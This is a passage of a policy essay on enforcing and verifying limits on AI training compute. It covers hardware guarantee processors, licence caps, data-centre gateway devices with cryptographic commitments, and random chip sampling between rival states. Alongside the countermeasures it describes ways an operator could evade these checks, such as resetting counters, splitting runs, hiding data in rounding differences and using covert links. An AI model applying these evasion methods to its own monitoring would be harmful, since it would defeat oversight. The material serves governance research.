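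Better record-keeping could achieve much of this without new chips. Large clusters use scheduling software that logs which chips worked on which job. A regulator could require the company to keep those logs and file a digital fingerprint of them every day. Inspectors or independent auditors could later check the logs against the fingerprints, so the company couldn't rewrite the logs undetected once an investigation began. It could still falsify them from the start, but it would have to do so every day of the run, and more of its staff would have to know.

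## Enforcing a training licence in hardware

None of the laws in force requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The EU AI Act requires only a notification, and the California and New York laws cover how developers manage risk. Under a licensing rule, a developer would apply before training, and the regulator would decide whether the run may start and how large it may get. A developer could break that rule by training without a licence, so some researchers want chips that would block unlicensed training.

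### Who wants licences

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes two compute thresholds for training runs. The US government would ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same, warning that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies operating in the US would also have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speeds assumed earlier, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, and reaching 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 290,000.

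Calls for a compute threshold are older than that. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists several from 2023, including *Taking Control*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Miotti's later *A Narrow Path*, written with other colleagues, also proposes licences above a set level of compute. US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in 2023 that included licensing by an independent oversight body, but Congress has not enacted it.

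A regulator could run a training licence scheme through applications, inspections and fines alone. Ansari rates reporting-based licensing as deployable now and chip-enforced licensing as still needing research. Aguirre favours chip enforcement. *Keep the Future Human* describes metered training, in which a user gets permission for a certain number of operations and can't continue the computation past that number without new permission.

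### The guarantee processor

The most detailed design for such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple had the idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering in detail.

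The main addition is a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, and some of what is happening inside it. The guarantee processor keeps a record, checks it against a set of rules, and can block the chip if the next operation would break a rule.

A protective enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. If its sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its secret keys and can also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. The circuit that does this is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. It has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under the US standard for this kind of protection, and none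 was an AI chip. They think a state could probably break into even the best current enclosures.

The guarantee processor could count operations on one chip by reading the chip's counters, analysing the programs sent to the chip, or estimating the work from its power use. It could also recompute a random sample of results to check that the chip did what the developer claims.

The harder problem is adding up the count across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each chip starts with a new identity number and a count of zero. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each. The receiving chip merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for any chip listed in both.

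Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the messages carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so A gets the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider small next to the gigabytes that chips already exchange.

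The rules are software, so the regulator can change them after the chips are sold. A guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it. To stop owners from ignoring updates, the chip could refuse to run unless it had installed a recent one, for example within the past three months.

### A licensed run that reaches its cap

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 29,000 H100s, has a licence for exactly that amount, and every chip has a guarantee processor. The cluster performs about 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the logged total rises by about 1% of the cap each day.

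On day 90 the model is still improving, and the developer asks for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator agrees, it signs a licence with a cap of 1.2 × 10²⁶, the developer loads the file onto the chips, and training can continue until day 120. If the regulator refuses, the guarantee processors block further training on day 100. The block would come slightly late, because each chip has the others' counts only as of their last exchange. With an exchange every six seconds, the cluster could overshoot by about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the cap.

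Running the developer's finished model also takes operations, and these use weights (the numbers that make up the model) whose log already stands at 10²⁶. A simple limit on the log's total would therefore stop the model from answering a single question. The rule has to distinguish operations that change the model from those that only run it. Petrie and Aarne list recognising gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights that makes up training, among the checks that still need to be developed.

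The developer might instead save the model, restart the chips so that their counts return to zero, and load the model again disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had confirmed its source or it was at least three months old. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in steps of 10²⁶ would then need ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, which adds 27 months of waiting to the training time. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and put the total at 30 months or more.

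The logs would also help with some of the loopholes in today's thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four: fine-tuning a model, reusing a trained model (such as by distillation), expanding a model after training it, and spending more computation on each answer. As long as everything stays on FlexHEG chips, a model made in any of the first three ways would inherit the log of the model it came from. The log of a "student" trained on the outputs of a 10²⁶ FLOP "teacher" would start at 10²⁶ FLOP.

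This could easily go too far, because a small company that trained a spam filter on the teacher's answers would also inherit 10²⁶ FLOP and might need a licence. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of outside data without an explanation, but keep a running total so that they don't add up to a large amount. That would help the company, but the regulator would have to decide how much text counts as small.

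A developer could get around the logs by training several specialised models separately, each below the cap, and sending every question to whichever model handles it best. Petrie and colleagues concede that the chips could not easily detect that these models belong to one system, though they expect the result to be less capable than a single large model. Even with a lock in every chip, the regulator would therefore still need developers to report basic facts about their runs, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, so that it could look for many similar runs at the same time.

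### Three ways to count operations

The guarantee processor has two alternatives. The first reuses the performance counters that chips already contain and adds logic that stops the chip when it reaches the maximum set by its licence. The second uses the thousands of small security blocks described earlier, each of which subtracts from an allowance as it works.

| Method | What it can count | Main advantage | Main weakness |
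|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Work done by one chip | Cheapest, since the H100 already has them | Designed for debugging, so the owner can get at them through firmware |
| Distributed security blocks | Work done by the circuits that each block controls | An attacker has to defeat most of them | No shared enclosure, and little room in each block for defences |
| Guarantee processor | Work behind a result, across many chips | One enclosure can protect everything | A single point of failure that must also keep up with the chip's traffic |

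Only the guarantee processor can limit a particular training run, while the other two mechanisms limit individual chips. A regulator could divide 10²⁶ FLOP among 29,000 chips, giving each an allowance of 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. But a developer with another 29,000 chips that had allowances for serving customers could add them to the run and exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without any chip exceeding its allowance.

Ansari also doubts that the security blocks can stay as small as they are in Petrie's design. Protecting the cryptography against an attacker who measures its power use takes extra circuitry, and a block of about 40,000 transistors has little room for it.

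Ansari regards the overhead of checking all the chip's traffic as an open question for the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate the part of it that comes from encryption. Encrypting everything on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting only the slower traffic that leaves the server would take about 0.5%. They expect specialised hardware to do the encryption itself with almost no delay, because it can prepare most of the calculation before the data arrives.

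Ansari prefers existing counters for domestic regulation, which makes sense for checking reports but much less for a lock, because a company willing to train without a licence will also be willing to reset a counter.

### Five to eight years

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. As Ansari reports it, on-chip mechanisms would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure. They guess that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and use Epoch AI data to estimate that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

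If chipmakers started in January 2027, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and early 2035 on the CNAS figures, and between late 2030 and late 2034 on Petrie and Aarne's. Ansari expects the leverage over chipmaking to end between 2032 and 2036, so a slow project could easily finish after it has ended.

Retrofitting existing machines might take only two to four years if it goes smoothly. Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace or reprogram the network card, which already handles the data passing between servers. They budget $10 million to $100 million for an outside team to develop a working version. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to at least 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The team would also need help from data-centre operators, who are unlikely to replace their network hardware voluntarily.

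Until the lock is widespread, a company can train on older chips without it. A domestic regulator could require large developers to do licensed runs only on the new chips, but it would then have to inspect their other chips, which is much of the work the lock was supposed to save.

### A lock or a fine?

A domestic regulator has good reasons to prefer fines. The example run uses 29,000 chips for 100 days at an address the regulator knows. If the regulator hears about an unlicensed run on day 30, it has 70 days to get a court order. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that weaker security may be enough domestically, because a company would struggle to hide a serious effort to defeat that security.

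A lock's mistakes would also be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a false alarm that stopped the example run for a day would waste about $1.4 million. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that companies would bear an extra cost of 5% to comply with a regulation, which is $7 million for this run.

But a fine comes after the violation and possibly after the harm. It does little to deter a company that is about to go bankrupt, and it can't recover a stolen model. These limits matter less if a model becomes dangerous when the developer releases it, because the regulator can still step in after training, though there may be no time to do so if the danger begins during training or in-house use.

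A lock also binds people whom the regulator can't fine, such as thieves and rogue employees. This argument is rather weak for a full training run, because an employee could hardly take over 29,000 chips for three months unnoticed. It is much stronger for fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1% of the original computation. Even at 1%, someone could fine-tune the example model on 290 chips in 100 days. The guarantee processors could stop that, since the altered model would inherit the original's log, but only if the weights never leave the protected chips unencrypted.

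Petrie and Aarne describe a halfway option for existing chips, which combines firmware that needs a periodic licence with software that keeps a signed record of what the chips ran. The regulator would renew the licence only after auditors had seen evidence that the work stayed within the rules. With 30-day licences, a developer could complete about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a forbidden run before its chips stopped. For a regulator that can also impose fines, the halfway option looks like the better place to start. O'Gara and colleagues make a reasonable case for researching the full lock anyway, because hardware takes so long to develop that a government that waits until it needs the lock will be too late.

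### Who gets to change the rules

A company can contest a fine before paying it, but if a licensing mechanism disables its chips, it has to appeal while its data centre is idle. This gives the regulator most of the power, even when the regulator is wrong.

The ability to update the rules adds to that power. A regulator that can lower the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP can use the same channel to ban a type of model or to make chips report what their owners are doing. Dalrymple's original idea was meant to prevent this by having chips enforce the rules without reporting to anyone, and by having some rules limit future rules. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions, partly because somebody would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one.

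Requiring several signatures is easier. In a domestic version, signatures from the regulator and a court might be enough to change the cap, while a new kind of rule would also need approval from an independent body. Petrie and colleagues also propose a "bill of rights", a basic set of permissions that would remain even if a licence expired. It could, for example, always allow small clusters or widely used models that the authorities had approved as safe. If these permanent rules contain a loophole, however, the regulator can't reliably close it later.

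Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the verification, and whether an agency such as the FBI could put the information in a national database of chip use and location. Their proposed limit on data collection is fairly loose, because it would allow snapshots of a model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A law requiring such firmware would probably face a legal challenge, since the iPhone dispute left open whether the government may force a company to help. A guarantee processor could reveal much less, because it can confirm that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP without giving the exact figure.

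Ansari warns that large AI companies could also use control over computing to keep out competitors, and that academic and open-source research could suffer. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP makes this more likely than one of 10²⁶, because a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Most of these objections are to the lock, but Petrie and colleagues point out that the same hardware can be set to verify claims without enforcing anything. They argue that this would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. A developer could then prove that its training run stayed within the licence, and if it couldn't prove this, the regulator would have to go to court.

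## Verifying training limits at a rival state's declared data centres

A government that doubts a rival state's figures cannot go to court, as a regulator could with a company, so the evidence has to be convincing by itself.

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and each declares its large data centres to the other. One Chinese site has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, so it could break the limit in about 29 days. China says the site trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which took about two weeks, and has since done nothing but answer users' questions with it. The United States wants to check this claim, and China wants the same assurance about American sites.

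The operator is now a state. It may have designed the chips, it controls the building, and it can threaten employees who talk.

### Why a signed report isn't enough

If the Chinese site uses Huawei chips, each chip could sign a count of its operations. But a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the count is accurate, and a company under Chinese jurisdiction designed the counter and the firmware. A hidden circuit could keep the count accurate during inspections and halve it afterwards.

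The United States would struggle to find such a circuit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps with techniques that destroy it. An inspector could take apart a random sample of chips, but this is slow because each chip has tens of billions of transistors.

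Using American chips would still leave both sides with reasons for distrust. Washington might trust Nvidia's design, but Chinese specialists would have physical access to the chips for years and could tamper with them. Beijing would suspect that the chips were being used to spy on it.

Chips also have accidental flaws. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student with a laptop, broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, cites that case and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD security technologies. Chipmakers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. At $30,000 a chip, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

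### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues split verification into four questions. Did the operator describe each declared job accurately? Did each job follow the rule? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the operator have large clusters that it hasn't declared? A cheater will exploit whichever question the verifier answers worst, so an excellent answer to one doesn't make up for a poor answer to another.

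The paper proposes six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code and data that the chip processes | A backdoor or a design flaw |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Encryption without a shared key; links that nobody has tapped |
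| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Secret work that fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A small team that is loyal or frightened |
| Interviews | What employees give away under questioning | Well-rehearsed lies |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, computer networks and human sources | Good counterintelligence |

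The chip's own features would give the clearest view of what it did, because the other layers provide only indirect evidence from outside the chip. Network taps come closest to that view, but to capture everything that passes between chips, engineers would have to modify some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre, much of it proprietary or packaged with the chip. Taps placed farther away, such as between server racks, are easier to install but capture less.

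Sensors let the verifier compare the electricity and time that a job used with what it should have needed. If China said that its 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run had taken 29 days instead of the expected two weeks, the job would look too slow, and the verifier would ask what else the chips had been doing. With a 5% margin of error, however, 5,000 of the site's 100,000 chips could do secret work undetected, and at 40% utilisation they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months.

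The three layers that depend on people need little new technology and could start soonest. Many people could know about a large run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. In the earlier calculation, exposure was likely when 200 employees might each report a hidden run. That calculation assumed that they decide independently, which is a much weaker assumption in a state that can punish them or their families.

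Baker and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face meetings between employees and the verifier, with anonymous reporting and financial rewards. If everyone has to attend, nobody attracts suspicion by meeting an inspector. These measures would do little against a violation by a few carefully chosen and closely watched people, and a violation may require fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

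Interviews can expose violations even when employees try to hide them, because many employees have to tell the same false story. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing such detectors because governments could abuse them. Intelligence work doesn't need the other side's consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a third country may be unable to check an accusation based on secret sources.

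The argument for using several layers is that a state that cheats has to get past all of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. The layers can also strengthen one another, since a state that tampers with sensors needs engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that changing a chip's design normally takes several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

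The six layers probably won't provide six independent chances to detect a violation. Taps and sensors may both rely on the same trusted facility to analyse their data, and a campaign of intimidation would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

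### Separate devices and a shared data centre

Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, propose a scheme that depends much less on the AI chips. Its two main parts are narrow-purpose verification hardware installed in each side's data centres and a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, where computers can run confidential checks.

The analysis deliberately assumes difficult conditions: states can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power needed, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

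The verification hardware can be far simpler than an AI chip because it only has to record or measure something. It doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, so the two states could make it together in an older factory. Baker and colleagues also propose that both sides use the same openly published design. Before installing the devices, the operator would scan them and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions.

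The devices produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. A commitment is usually a hash, the output of a function that turns a file of any size into a string often 32 bytes long. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash or make a different file with the same hash. If China gives the United States the hash of a document today and shows the document to a trusted judge next year, the judge can tell whether China has changed even one letter.

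The parties would use the shared data centre to judge compliance. They would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither would see the other's data. Baker and colleagues describe a similar "trusted cluster" and specify who controls what. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust their results. The operator controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, and checks everyone who leaves, so it can limit what gets out.

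The commitments could also come from the confidential computing features already in some AI chips, the trusted execution environments described in the first section. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such features with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Presumably none of the three suspected the chipmaker of working for one of the others, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the features would work between rivals. Harack and colleagues suggest running both versions in parallel, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat two different kinds of hardware.

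### One check from start to finish

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for the network device. The design puts a "secure gateway device" on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. This is meant to show whether the traffic matches the declared work, which at the Chinese site is only answering questions with a declared model. A check that uses both the gateway devices and the shared data centre could go as follows.

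1. **Record.** A user's question enters the data centre through the gateway, and the model's answer leaves through it. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
2. **Commit.** The gateway hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the American verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre diverts some of the light to the Chinese operator, who can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides note the time.
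3. **Store.** The operator keeps the question, the answer and the settings that the model used. It has already committed to the model itself.
4. **Pick.** Weeks later, the verifier chooses one of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind it. The operator delivers the data to the trusted facility, where the verifier can't read it.
5. **Match the hash.** The facility hashes the delivered data again. If the result differs from the hash on file, the operator has delivered something else.
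6. **Re-run and compare.** The facility gives the declared model the same question with the same settings. If the answer matches the recorded one, it reports a pass, and otherwise a failure.

A secretly trained model would have to leave the building to be used elsewhere. If the operator sent it out openly, the gateway would have hashes for about a terabyte of data that couldn't have come from the declared work. If the operator disguised pieces of it as answers to users, rerunning the declared model wouldn't reproduce those answers. The verifier can check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1% of records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

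Some packet fields have to be random for security, and whoever chose the values could hide a message in them. The gateway therefore uses a digital coin flip, in which each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Each side can watch the gateway's output through its own splitter, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

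| Information | Does the operator know it? | Does the verifier know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and time of each record | Yes | Yes |
| The question and answer behind a hash | Yes | No |
| The model's weights and code | Yes | No |
| Which records the verifier picked | Yes, once asked for them | Yes |
| Contents of the verifier's secret tests | No | Yes |
| Pass or fail | Yes | Yes |

The secret tests in the table would check whether a model follows other rules, such as a ban on certain dangerous abilities. They would stay secret so that the operator can't prepare the model for them. The operator also needs to know that the tests won't be used to copy the model, so the facility would release only a very small result, such as a single yes or no.

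A failed check wouldn't prove that China had cheated, because the cause could be a software error or a lost file. Baker and colleagues list steps for handling ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification, then focused investigations, and then temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties.

### Training that never leaves the building

The gateway monitors what crosses the boundary of the data centre, but a training run happens inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device prevents the export of results from secret work but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. An operator could train a forbidden model, use it inside the building to solve one military problem, and send out the answer in a short message. Blocking every short message is probably impossible, so the verifier also needs taps within the cluster or sensors that account for how the chips' time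 is used.

Re-running can check the declared training too. The operator would save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and commit to each copy and to the data used between copies. The verifier picks an interval, and the facility starts from the earlier copy, trains on the same data, and compares the result with the later copy. Six seconds of work by 100,000 chips would take a facility with 1,000 chips about ten minutes, if it ran as efficiently. Further tests are needed to catch an operator that fabricates a plausible record of training it never did, which might be possible.

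The facility may also need the same kind of chip as the operator, because different chips round numbers differently, which can change a model's answer. That could bring back the untrusted chips that the scheme was supposed to avoid. Imitating the operator's chips in software on other hardware would get around this, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it takes about 10,000 times as much computing. Cankaya and colleagues list imitation as one option. The other is to use the operator's type of chip and control everything that goes in and out of it, so that the verifier doesn't need to trust it.

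Rounding is also the largest known weakness of the gateway. If the facility accepts answers that are nearly right, the operator can hide information in the differences. For a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Requiring exact matches would prevent most of this leakage. Exact matching already works when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are identical, and in 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

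The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave the building. A hidden radio link or a signal sent along the power lines would bypass it. Cameras in sealed housings and inspections during construction, both of which nuclear inspectors already use, would make such a link harder to install. These measures wouldn't rule one out, because the operator owns the building and may have years to look for a way round them.

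### How long it would take to build

Harack and colleagues don't think anyone could verify rules on data-centre computing today. They expect it to be possible after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. The devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, whereas chips with new built-in features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI computing. They leave the cost of the network version open, and say more research is needed on how hard it would be to deploy at scale and how long that would take. The estimate of several months is therefore best read as what might be possible for a simple device with strong political backing.

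Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. They have not built the hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have already built hardware that cleans packets at that speed, so the gap is less serious than it looks. But nobody has yet shown that the pieces work together or hired specialists to attack the complete device.

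Sensors and taps inside the cluster would be a much bigger job. To keep the margin of error small, the verifier might need one for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

Research funding has been small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 for work on guarantee processors, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Both sums come from philanthropic funders, and together they are about a tenth of the cost of the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example. A government that wanted this technology ready for a negotiation could speed up its development considerably for very little money.

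### Espionage and sovereignty

Even a working system would require each state to let its rival's equipment and inspectors into some of its most valuable facilities. Much of the technical research does not address this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility and excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

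A monitoring device could contain a hidden transmitter, or a function that shuts down the data centre in a crisis. A simple, jointly made device that sends only hashes reduces this risk a good deal, since the operator can examine the device and watch its only outgoing fibre. Sensors and taps spread through a cluster are harder to justify given this risk, because they are far more numerous and are closer to the secrets.

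Sceptics have better reasons to worry about the shared data centre. It would handle the weights of both countries' leading models, which would make it an exceptional target for spies, and one bribed technician might be enough to leak them. Harack and colleagues say that developing a realistic plan for securing it still requires research. The parties could limit the damage from a leak by keeping their newest models out of the data centre for some months, but the verifier would then learn about a violation months late.

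Military computing is probably the hardest case. A country that uses the same data centre for weapons research and a commercial chatbot won't want foreign inspectors there. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. Declaring a site also shows an enemy where to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, although they had few other ways to get the treaties they wanted.

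Many officials doubt that the other side would negotiate in good faith. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. There is distrust in Washington too. Asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. Verification is meant to address that worry, but it does little to reassure a government that regards the whole agreement as a trick.

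The current talks are about something much easier than verifying training limits. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

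The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, a week before a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He did not mention training limits or inspections. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

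A pilot would require much less of both governments than a treaty. Each could install a gateway at one civilian data centre that runs only models whose weights are already public, and let the other side's engineers try to circumvent it.

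## Catching a forbidden training run by sampling chips

A gateway at the edge of a data centre can't detect a training run whose results never leave the building. But the chips used for the run could hold evidence of it, and the verifier could examine a random sample instead of every chip. A forbidden run occupies thousands of chips for months, and the sample needs to include only one of them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built the first detailed scheme of this kind. It works in four steps:

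1. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It hashes the copy and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to.
2. The operator keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The operator gives the verifier hashes of all this and states which transcript explains each snapshot.
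3. The verifier picks chips at random. An inspector checks each one's serial number, reads its log and looks for signs of tampering.
4. A computing cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the transcript, to test whether that training would really have produced the weights in the snapshot.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights before each one. Large models don't fit on one chip, so a snapshot captures only a slice of the weights. A slice is enough to identify the run because it contains millions or billions of numbers, and another run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

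If the operator conceals a forbidden run, any chip used in that run will hold a hash that doesn't correspond to any transcript the operator has provided. If the operator hands over the true transcript, the verifier can see the violation in it. To avoid detection, the operator would have to tamper with the chips or forge a transcript.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips took part in the run. A chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of being uninvolved. If the verifier inspects *s* chips, the probability that all of them are uninvolved is (1 − *f*)ˢ, so the probability of catching at least one is

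*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ.

For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs to inspect a sample *s* of roughly 3/*f* chips, where *f* is the fraction of chips that took part in the run. That is about 300 chips if 1% took part and about 3,000 if 0.1% did. A larger total stock requires a larger sample only because the same run takes up a smaller share of it.

For example, suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and China secretly uses 29,000 H100s for a run twice that size. At 40% utilisation, the run passes the limit after 100 days and continues for another 100, so any snapshot from the second half is evidence of a violation. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimated, the run uses about 1% of them. Inspecting 300 chips at random at the end of the run would catch it with 95% probability.

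China could instead use 2,900 chips, or 0.1% of its stock, but the second half would then take 1,000 days. A verifier who inspects 300 chips every 100 days would inspect 3,000 in that time and have the same 95% chance of detecting the run. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Stretching the run does delay detection, since the first 300 inspections would have only a 26% chance of finding anything. Using more chips for less time doesn't help the operator either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same.

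Some of the chips used in a run won't have logged a snapshot yet. If a chip logs one every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one after 30 days. The table gives Shavit's figures for the inspections needed each year, which allow for chips with no snapshots. The figures assume a year-long run on H100s at full speed and a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end.

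| Run size | Chips used | Inspections a year, out of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, out of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model) | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 412,000 | Run too large for this stock | 58 |

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the listed size, for the same reason as in the treaty example. A verifier who wants to be sure of catching runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to set the legal limit at half that.

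Shavit also estimates the staff needed to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. This would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That pace of four or five chips per working day seems optimistic if each inspection has to find subtle tampering. At 100 chips a year each, the work would require 2,320 inspectors.

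### Known chips, drawn at random

The formula covers only the chips on the verifier's list. Shavit proposes compiling that list at the factories and tracking each chip to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips. Chips that never get onto the list are a separate and serious problem for a ban on frontier training.

Shavit accepts that the operator would have to be allowed to exempt even some listed chips from logging until there is a reliable way to distinguish large-scale training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. If China exempted 5% of its 2.8 million chips, 140,000 would have no logs, nearly five times as many as the forbidden run needs.

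The location of the listed chips doesn't affect the chance that sampling catches a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that breaks a training limit to spread the work over many smaller sites. This would make the run harder to spot from outside, but the run would still use the same share of the country's chips. However, the verifier has to sample chips from the whole country, because a government could make several companies contribute a few chips each.

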